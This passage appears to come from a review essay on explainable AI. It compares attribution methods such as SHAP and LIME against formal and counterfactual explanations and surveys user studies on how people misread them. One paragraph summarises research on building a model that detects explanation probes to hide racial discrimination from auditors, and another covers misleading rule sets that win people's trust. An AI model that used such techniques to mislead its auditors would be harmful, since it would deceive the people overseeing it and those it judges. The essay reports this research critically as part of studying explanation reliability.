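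Testing explanations against known answers also has limits. If researchers know the rule that generated the data but train an ordinary network on it, the network may learn a shortcut instead, and a faithful explanation of that shortcut will score poorly. Sometimes there is no single right answer. In the toy model, the effect of low income depends on the debt, so no single bar can fully represent it. A method that works on a small artificial problem may also fail on a large model.

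On real data, the faithfulness of attributions varies widely between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness on a scale where random attributions would score about 0 and perfect ones 1. Attributions averaged between 0.6 and 0.7 for models of California house prices, but only about 0.3 for models of wine quality, where the eleven chemical measurements are correlated. Both results are far better than chance, but a bank that checked its explanation method on one dataset could not assume that it works equally well on another.

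### When methods disagree

Many practitioners discover the problem without running any test, when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

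Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods, including LIME and SHAP. One test used a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with seven features per defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highest the features the other ranked lowest. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

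Images were an exception for LIME and SHAP, which both rated whole regions of a photograph and produced rankings with a correlation of about 0.90. But two other methods that rated individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how finely a method divides the input.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a follow-up survey with pairs of charts, 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements described either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

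These results show that practitioners get inconsistent explanations, but not how many of those explanations are unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because the methods compute different quantities. The toy model supports their argument, since changing the comparison applicant reversed the order of its two features without making either chart wrong. This defence works for a specialist who knows which comparison each method makes, but a loan officer who sees one chart labelled "reasons for refusal" has no way of knowing that another was possible.

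*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that explanations can also be made wrong deliberately. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises such copies and treats them fairly but refuses real applicants because of their race. The charts would then show harmless reasons. The paper doesn't measure how often anyone does this, and most developers have no wish to deceive themselves. The risk matters most to auditors, who have to examine models built by the companies they are investigating.

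### Explanations with a guarantee

Some researchers want explanations whose faithfulness they can prove. *Communications of the ACM* published a case for this approach, *Explainability is Not a Game*. It defines a formal explanation of an output as a set of features X that satisfies

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

where v is the case in question and κ is the model's decision. In words, as long as the features in X keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever happens to the rest. The set must also contain nothing superfluous, so dropping any feature would break the guarantee.

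The refused applicant in the toy model has exactly one such explanation, low income together with high debt. Neither the surrogate nor the SHAP chart preserved this combination. An approved applicant with neither feature has two explanations, because adequate income and low debt are each enough for approval. A companion form, the contrastive explanation, lists a smallest set of features whose change could alter the decision. The refused applicant has two of these, income alone and debt alone, which match the two counterfactuals.

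The article uses these definitions to criticise SHAP. In its example, a college uses a model to predict how many activities each student will join. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts four or seven for those who study arts, depending on where they come from, and none for the rest. The example considers an honours student from a city who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction, yet its SHAP value is exactly zero, while her home and her subject both have nonzero values.

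Honours status gets a SHAP value of zero because its effects on the prediction cancel out when SHAP averages over every order of adding the features. Adding honours status first lowers the average prediction from about 1.4 to 1, while adding it last raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.

SHAP's defenders can correctly reply that the zero measures how much honours status moves the prediction on average. But few people who read "honours status: 0" would guess that honours status had determined the outcome. The article also cites experiments suggesting that tools like SHAP fail by their own definition too, because their approximate values had almost no correlation with the exact Shapley values, at least for models with many features.

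Formal explanations take a lot of computation because the software has to rule out exceptions among all possible inputs, and 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion inputs. Algorithms can avoid checking each one, but the article itself lists the computational difficulty as a drawback. The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment, so an explanation may have to include a feature only to rule out exceptions among such inputs. Finally, the guarantee concerns only the decision, so the toy applicant would learn that both features were needed for the refusal but not how the score reached 70.

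Engineers can also build a model so that its explanations meet a definition from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions that a training procedure can aim for. The first, agreement, requires attributions to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. The second, validity, rules out tests on inputs unlike the training data. According to the paper, gradient methods fail agreement, and methods that blank out parts of the input fail validity. The definition is more precise than most claims of faithfulness because it states which changes and how much error it allows.

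### Would a faithful explanation equal the model?

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation captured everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a reader who doesn't know where cannot fully trust the explanation or the model.

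One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula gave weight to race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend on age in a way that a simple formula cannot represent, and that the weight on race may reflect the part of age's effect that the formula missed. The toy surrogate makes a similar error, since it spreads the effect of a combination over two separate features.

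However, the argument assumes that an explanation is meant to reproduce the whole computation, and many are meant to cover much less. "Without the high debt, the score would be 30 and the lender would approve" is completely true of the toy model, but nobody could rebuild the model from it. Formal explanations are another counterexample, because they come with a proof and can still be short. So Rudin is right about surrogate models, but a post-hoc explanation can be completely true if it covers only one aspect of what the model does.

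This reply doesn't resolve her worry about the reader, who has to know which aspect the explanation covers. US credit law shows what can go wrong. A lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant, to choose the reasons.

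Shanklin and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation divides the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed items. If that figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

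Ranking the reasons by the effect of correcting each one isn't always better. If the model adds a penalty whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Both rankings reflect something true about the model, so the lender has to choose between them based on what the applicant needs to know.

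## What makes an explanation intuitive to a decision-maker

Once a lender has chosen which true reasons to report, it still has to make sure people can use them. An explanation that succeeds at this is usually called "intuitive", but the word covers four properties that don't always occur together.

An explanation is comprehensible if the reader can understand it, and plausible if it agrees with what the reader already believes or finds convincing. It supports correct inference if the conclusions the reader draws from it are true of the model. It is relevant if it bears on the decision the reader has to make.

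The explanation "the classifier chose atheism because the post contains the word 'Posting'" is true and easy to understand, but it seems implausible. A crisp outline of a lung looks plausible to a doctor, even if the heatmap method would draw nearly the same outline for a network with random weights. In that case, the doctor would be wrong to infer from the outline that the network has learned to examine lungs.

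A decision-maker can draw a correct conclusion from an explanation that isn't relevant to the decision. Suppose the loan officer knows that the refused applicant starts a better-paid job next month, and the screen shows "without the high debt, the score would be 30". The officer understands this, believes it and correctly concludes that the model would approve the applicant without the debt, but still doesn't know whether the new job changes the outcome. A relevant explanation can also be too complex to understand. A judge could learn from the complete COMPAS formula that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, but few judges would notice this among more than 130 factors.

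Relevance is hard to build into a method because it depends on the reader's situation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a think tank that studies European regulation, argues that what counts as meaningful depends on the user and the task, including how much time the user has and how much is at stake. It also says that simplifying an explanation makes it easier to understand but removes details that some users may need.

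### A correct chart that misleads

The toy loan model shows how a reader can understand a correct explanation and still reach a wrong conclusion. The refused applicant has a score of 70, and the loan officer sees the SHAP chart "low income 35, high debt 25". The applicant asks whether paying off the debt would be enough. The officer subtracts 25 from 70, gets 45, and says no, because 45 is still above the refusal threshold of 40. But without the debt, the model would give a score of 30 and approve the loan.

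| Change | Score the officer expects | Model's score | Decision the officer expects | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debt | 70 − 25 = 45 | 30 | Refuse | Approve |
| Raise the income | 70 − 35 = 35 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| Both | 70 − 60 = 10 | 10 | Approve | Approve |

The officer's estimate is 15 points too high for either change alone. The Shapley calculation split the 30-point surcharge for the combination equally between the two features, but removing either feature removes the whole surcharge. When only the income changes, the officer predicts the right decision from the wrong score, so the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

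The chart is correct by its own definition, since 25 is the average effect of the debt over the two orders of adding the features. Local accuracy, the property that makes the numbers add up, may encourage the misreading, because it then seems natural that subtracting one number should give what the total would be without that feature.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller draws four main conclusions from his survey of research on everyday explanation. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They rarely expect a complete list of causes and are content with one or two, which the explainer selects, often with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "most applicants like you default" is a poor answer unless the explainer also says why they default. And they treat explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer considers what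 the other person seems to believe.

Philosophers call the "that" in "why this rather than that?" the foil, and people often leave it unstated. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "rather than approve me", or "when you approved my brother, who earns the same". If the brother has little debt, the applicant's debt alone answers the second question. Miller and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that questions with a foil are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases.

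An attribution also contrasts the applicant with a reference, which could be someone like the brother. But the developer usually chooses the reference, and the reader may have a different one in mind or not know that there is one.

The common forms of explanation meet these expectations unevenly.

| Form | Answers "why this rather than that?" | Gives a few selected causes | Takes follow-up questions |
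|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Only against its own reference | Only if the display cuts the list short | No |
| LIME list | No | Yes, those with the largest weights | No |
| Heatmap | No | It marks a region but names no cause | No |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Yes, if the change is small | No, though a lender can offer several |
| Similar cases | Only if a case had the other outcome | No, the reader has to find the cause | No |
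| Formal explanation | In its contrastive form | Usually, but the set can be long | No |

Counterfactuals are the most intuitive of the six forms of explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that they embody Miller's principles, above all contrast. But none of the six is a conversation. MYCIN came closer, since doctors could ask it questions. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) describes dialogue models that would let the reader question and challenge an explanation.

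*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes model reconciliation, a robotics method in which a robot tailors its explanation to what a person believes about the robot and includes only the relevant details. The explanation contrasts the robot's plan with a foil, which is any plan the person might have expected instead. The method needs an estimate of the person's beliefs, which a lender writing to a stranger doesn't have.

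Miller's conclusions are about explanations between people, who share much background knowledge. They are a good source of ideas for software, but they don't establish that readers will draw correct inferences from an explanation based on them.

### What readers infer from faithful explanations

Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw a model's predictions of whether a person was at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a small decision tree or a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Because both models are transparent, the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful to the model, so any mistakes came from how participants read the explanations.

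Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Participants could judge one statement as true or false from the explanation. The other was about something related that the explanation didn't cover, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on what it shows | What it leaves open |
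|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one person's result changes as two features vary | 85% | Whether those two features matter most |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | Whether raising a feature raises the risk |
| Counterfactual | A change that would turn high risk into low risk | 53% | Whether the features in it matter most |
| The model itself | The equation or the tree | 50% | How features combine, or which matters most for one person |

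Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations did not settle. They did best with counterfactuals, at 39% correct, and significantly worse with the other three kinds of explanation. Many people assumed, for example, that the two features on a decision surface were the most important ones, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. For feature importance and for the model itself, participants who made this kind of mistake were more confident than those who avoided it.

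Some of these errors may come from the format. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. People who dislike admitting that they can't tell would produce the same pattern without misunderstanding anything. That reluctance can't explain the high confidence, however, and a loan officer with a customer waiting may be just as reluctant to say "I can't tell".

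Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. Participants understood the decision surface and the feature importance chart far better than the model itself, but they were not significantly worse at recognising what these two left open. Only the counterfactual differed significantly. The test statements also varied between the four kinds of explanation, and some may have been harder. A firmer result is that participants who scored well on what the explanations showed did no better on what they left out.

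The result for counterfactuals is a problem for anyone who bases explanation design on everyday conversation. In theory, counterfactuals fit Miller's principles best, but only 53% of the answers about them were correct, and participants rated them the least sufficiently detailed of the four. The score may understate how well participants understood them, because the statements required some reasoning. For instance, participants had to work out that if the explanation changed two features, changing only one would not have been enough. Still, Xuan and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment with a similar result. Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared answers to "why?", "why not?", "how to?" and "what if?" questions about a decision tree, and found that plain "why?" explanations led to the best understanding.

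Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002 how people feel they understand a topic in far more depth than they do. In 2021, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion in explainable AI, using explanations that divide a single output among its features, as SHAP does. Readers overestimated their understanding and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single outputs, according to Xuan and colleagues. A loan officer who has seen a few refusals with a long bar for debt might conclude that the model relies mostly on debt, even though debt alone never leads to a refusal in the toy model.

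### Data scientists make similar mistakes

These readers were mostly laypeople, and specialists might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

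The researchers had built six common problems into the task, mostly by altering the data. For instance, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Participants had a tutorial on their tool, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem. Even so, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, and four of the 11 noticed the age problem. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

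In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did. Few in either group voiced suspicions, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding, so the choice of tool matters even for specialists.

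Someone can read a spike in a chart correctly and still miss a fault in the data because they don't ask where the spike came from. But finding such faults is a main reason for giving data scientists these tools, and few participants could describe accurately what the charts showed.

### Starting from what the user needs

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by asking what users need before choosing a method. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Q. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller presented a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems. A designer finds out which questions matter to the users and then picks a method that answers those. Liao and Varshney point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) that counterfactuals suit the questions "why not?" and "how to be that?", where "that" is the result the person wanted.

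If the refused applicant in the toy model asks "how do I get approved?", the answer is to clear the debt or raise the income. A SHAP chart instead shows how much each feature contributes to the gap between this applicant and a reference, which few applicants would think to ask about. Starting from people's questions therefore helps make explanations relevant, but people can still misread the answers and draw the wrong conclusions.

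In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) examine what people do with an explanation. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in computer science courses. Each participant looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what they would do with it. The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions.

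The actions fall into three groups: using the system, such as opening a patient's record; acting outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist; and changing one's mind. Developers can use the catalogue to state in advance which action a piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take that action. For example, a bank might predict that a chart will lead loan officers to query a wrong debt figure, then count how often they do.

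The catalogue records what people said they would do with a non-interactive screen, so it provides predictions, not evidence that any explanation works. All five teachers taught computer science, so they were unusual users. The third group of actions is also an easy test for an explanation to pass. One doctor said they would trust the application more, and a misleading explanation could also increase trust.

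*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) built explanations from the way users already reason. The researchers asked ten people to think aloud while judging whether online reviews were fake. The participants distrusted reviews that were long and polished or that kept urging them to buy, and trusted reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which then classified reviews and gave reasons in the same terms. It called one review fake partly because the writer described the product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and then as a birthday gift for a son.

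Next, 166 online shoppers compared these texts with a standard display that highlights influential words. On average, they rated the text better on all six measures, from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). But they were probably reporting one general impression, since ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99.

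The study is good evidence that people find such texts comprehensible and plausible. It provides no evidence that people draw correct inferences from them, because the researchers measured only perceptions and did not test whether the texts were faithful. They had designed the instructions to mirror users' reasoning rather than the classifier's. One item asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which participants had no way of knowing. The highlighting also came from a different classifier, so the study did not compare two explanations of the same model.

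### Could training replace redesign?

A defender of current methods could reply that readers should be trained to use the explanations, rather than the explanations being redesigned for them. Doctors, for example, spend years learning to read X-rays. A loan officer who sees SHAP charts every day could learn in a few minutes not to subtract one bar from the total.

There is little evidence on whether training or expertise helps people understand explanations. The tutorials in the study by Kaur and colleagues didn't prevent the mistakes, but a short printout is weak training, and the more experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the rearranged charts. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, knowledge of machine learning and a technical background did not significantly affect whether people recognised what an explanation left out, while general education helped a little. But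 only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten novices with ten experts who used SHAP and two other methods. The experts were more critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were, which suggests that expertise helps people see gaps. With so few participants, though, the overall difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

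Training is a reasonable option for people who use the same tool every day, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one refusal letter and has to make sense of it alone.

It also can't supply information that the explanation lacks. Suppose another lender's model starts at 10, adds 35 for low income and 25 for high debt, and has no surcharge for the combination. The refused applicant scores 70 there too, and the SHAP chart is identical. But clearing the debt would lower the score to 45 at this lender, which is still a refusal, while in the toy model it would lead to approval. Even an officer who fully understands Shapley values could not tell from the chart whether clearing the debt would get the applicant approved.

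The officer needs more information, such as the counterfactual "without the high debt, the score would be 30". Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations in this way so that each covers what the other leaves out, but they have not yet tested whether people who read both make fewer mistakes.

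## When consistency and intuitiveness conflict

A loan officer who gets both the SHAP chart and the counterfactual has two faithful explanations, which together help more than either alone. In other cases, making an explanation easier to accept would make it less true.

Researchers mostly discuss this conflict in terms of faithfulness and plausibility, because an explanation can have either without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls on NLP researchers to separate faithfulness from the other qualities people want in an explanation, and to treat it as a matter of degree. Simplifying both properties to yes or no gives four combinations.

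| Explanation | Example | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The toy lender's "low income combined with high debt" | Little, though readers may infer more than it shows |
| Faithful but implausible | "Atheism, because the post contains the word 'Posting'" | Readers may reject a correct output, but they can also discover a fault |
| Unfaithful but plausible | "Refused because of unsteady employment", for a model that doesn't use employment | Readers trust the model for a reason it doesn't have |
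| Unfaithful and implausible | "Refused because of shoe size", for the same model | Readers look for a fault that doesn't exist, or stop reading explanations |

An unfaithful but plausible explanation is the most dangerous because nothing about it prompts the reader to check.

Even a faithful and plausible explanation can mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows this with text classifiers built in two parts. The first part selects words from a text, and the second classifies the text using only those words. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part sees nothing else. Readers naturally assume that the second part relied on what the words mean. But the first part could make the decision itself and signal it through its selection, for example by choosing words near the start of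 the text for one answer and near the end for the other.

To look for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, it predicted one two-part model's decisions with 69% accuracy and another's with 54%. The positions carried some information about the decisions, but this doesn't prove that the models used it.

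Faithfulness and intuitiveness can conflict in three ways. The model's output may depend on a reason that no expert would accept, the reason may be too long to keep in mind, or the reader may want only a few causes when any short list would distort the full explanation.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

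The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the team asked them about the rule. After careful thought, the doctors said the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care.

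The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might predict a lower risk for them. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

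The explanation "asthma lowers this patient's risk" is faithful to the model but looks wrong to a doctor. A researcher who scored explanations by their agreement with doctors would rate it low and prefer a chart that omitted asthma or showed it raising the risk. Doctors would find that chart more convincing, even though it would hide a fault in the model that they need to see.

The pattern is a fault only for some purposes. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who get the usual care, while a doctor is deciding what care to give.

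Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, with one graph per feature, on 14,199 patients from the same project. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. These patterns may have the same cause. The heart rate graph also looked odd because it showed the same risk at rates of 40 and 120. When the researchers checked the data, they found no recorded rates in that range, apparently because someone had entered all normal rates as zero.

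These discoveries depended on people who took an odd-looking graph seriously. Doctors can object to the asthma effect only if they see it, but seeing it doesn't guarantee that they will object, since the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed often accepted such oddities.

The asthma explanation is short, clear and relevant to the decision. It is unintuitive only because it is implausible, and repairing the model removes the conflict.

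### Long reasons and short lists

An explanation can be too long to use even when every reason in it is sensible. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It had 4,456 terms, each with its own graph. Together the graphs are a completely faithful explanation, but no doctor could read them all, so the researchers showed the six terms that raised a patient's risk the most.

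One patient had a 93% predicted probability of returning. The model adds its terms as log odds, the logarithm of the odds of returning, and on that scale the patient was about 5 points above the average. The six terms on the list contributed only 1.5 of those points, so more than two thirds of the difference came from terms that weren't listed. The list still sounds like a sufficient explanation because it included 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year.

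A short list can also give the wrong overall impression. Another patient had a predicted probability of 8.73%, slightly below the average of 8.91%. The six terms for this patient included a cancer of the womb, a tumour described as benign and a precancerous lesion of the breast. Each of them raised the patient's score in the model. But a doctor who read the list without the probability could easily conclude that the patient was likely to return, because the list left out everything that lowered the risk.

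Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't give a complete explanation. However, Miller's survey found that people are content with one or two causes, and many readers would therefore not ask for more.

### The argument against scoring by plausibility

Despite these risks, researchers often use plausibility to score explanation methods. Typically, people mark the important parts of a picture or text, and researchers measure how much the explanation overlaps with those marks. Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that among the papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues, 181 used quantitative tests, and 68 of those tested plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

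Jin and colleagues reject this practice. Their argument builds on the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew, and has six steps.

1. An explanation method should show how the model reached its output.
2. A model may reach its output in a way that people would not.
3. So agreement with people's reasons doesn't show that an explanation is correct.
4. People are more likely to follow an output with a plausible explanation.
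5. Choosing methods for plausibility makes the explanations of wrong outputs more plausible too.
6. So choosing methods for plausibility leads people to follow more wrong outputs.

Jin and colleagues support step 1 by comparing an explanation method to a telescope or microscope, which should show what is there rather than what the viewer expects. The pneumonia model illustrates step 2. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the Pointing Game showed what can go wrong when researchers ignore step 3.

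For step 4, Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer and a heatmap. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for scan difficulty also found that plausible heatmaps increased agreement. Still, surgeons who had reached the model's answer on their own would probably have rated its heatmap highly anyway, so this is only weak evidence that plausibility persuades people.

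For step 5, Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods on 370 test cases. They called an explanation misleading if it was highly plausible but the model gave the correct answer a low probability. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. The definition almost guarantees this, because the model's answers were the same for every method and only the plausibility could vary, so the result illustrates step 5 more than it tests it. The methods also differed in faithfulness. They saw the same tendency among five methods of similar faithfulness, but five were too few for a statistical test.

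A defender of plausibility could object to step 6 that persuasive explanations also lead people to follow more correct outputs, which helps if the model is more accurate than its users. Jin and colleagues reply with a theorem. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. The doctor follows the model with probability a, whether or not it is right, and otherwise decides alone. Their joint accuracy is

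a × 0.9 + (1 − a) × 0.8

The doctor's accuracy is highest when a is 1, where it equals the model's 90%. More persuasion can bring the doctor's accuracy closer to the model's but never above it, and a doctor who always follows the model does not improve on the model's accuracy.

To do better, the doctor has to follow the model more often when it is right. Suppose the doctor follows 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and is right in 80% of the remaining cases. Joint accuracy is then

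0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.931

Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to be convincing when the output is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Existing methods do this poorly. In an earlier brain tumour study by some of the same researchers, the correlation between the plausibility of explanations and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

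They don't object to every use of plausibility. Training a model to rely on the same features as experts may well improve the model, but it doesn't improve the method that explains it.

Their argument against choosing methods by plausibility alone is convincing. It is less clear that using plausibility to choose between two equally faithful methods would do harm, because they have little evidence on this. The pneumonia project suggests that plausibility is better used to test the model. A doctor's sense that something looks wrong is a valuable test, but only if nobody has already adjusted the explanation to look right.

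### Winning trust with misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) provide better evidence that plausible explanations win trust, because they varied the explanations and kept the model the same. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and considered earlier time in jail and missed court dates the most relevant.

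The researchers then built a model that the students ought to distrust, because it used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates. They explained it with three sets of if-then rules, each of which matched at least 97% of the model's predictions. 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Predictions matched | Would deploy the model |
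|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules A | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules B | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules C | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Rules can match a model's predictions without using its features because features are correlated. Suppose everyone with high debt in a lender's records also rents their home, and nobody else does. A rule that uses renting instead of debt would match the model's decision for every applicant in those records. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every prediction and still use entirely different features from the model.

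Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise. But the differences are large, and the students' written reasons confirmed that they were mainly looking for race and gender. The instructions warned them that the rules showed correlations rather than causes, but most of those who saw rules without race and gender trusted the model anyway. However, the study measured willingness to deploy a model, not willingness to follow its advice in a particular case.

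### Two defences of less literal explanations

Some researchers think close correspondence with the model matters less than this suggests. In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose systems based on language models that answer "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the AI decide?" In the paper's original version, they favoured "contextual plausibility" over strict correspondence with the algorithm. They argued that people often learn more from a slightly simplified explanation than from a precise one they can't understand.

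Their evidence came from six sessions of interviews and observation with nursing staff in Germany. The staff wanted concrete examples, advice that sounded like a colleague's and help with justifying their decisions in writing. None of them asked how a model worked. This is good evidence that technical explanations would not have met the staff's needs, but not that inaccurate explanations would be harmless. People with no interest in how a model works can still make mistakes if they are told something false about it.

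In one of the paper's own examples, a hospital system recommends reducing a patient's blood pressure medication, with SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. The paper proposes instead telling the user that the readings have been good and that the kidney tests show some decline. This explanation leaves out age, the second-largest contribution, and presents the blood pressure readings as a reason for the reduction, although their negative value would normally mean that they counted against it. It is much easier to understand than the SHAP values, but it misrepresents the basis for the recommendation.

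Meske and colleagues have since changed their position. In a revised version from 2026, they treat plausibility, fidelity, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge and usefulness for action as separate criteria, and state that plausibility does not replace fidelity. They allow an explanation to leave out details, but not to give reasons that the model doesn't support.

This rule is sensible, but a misleading explanation can still satisfy it. The six terms listed for the patient with slightly below-average risk were all true of the model, but the list was misleading because of what it left out. Meske and colleagues partly address this problem by having experts in the field and the organisation using the system decide which factors every explanation must include. For example, a hospital could require explanations to mention asthma whenever it affects a pneumonia patient's score.

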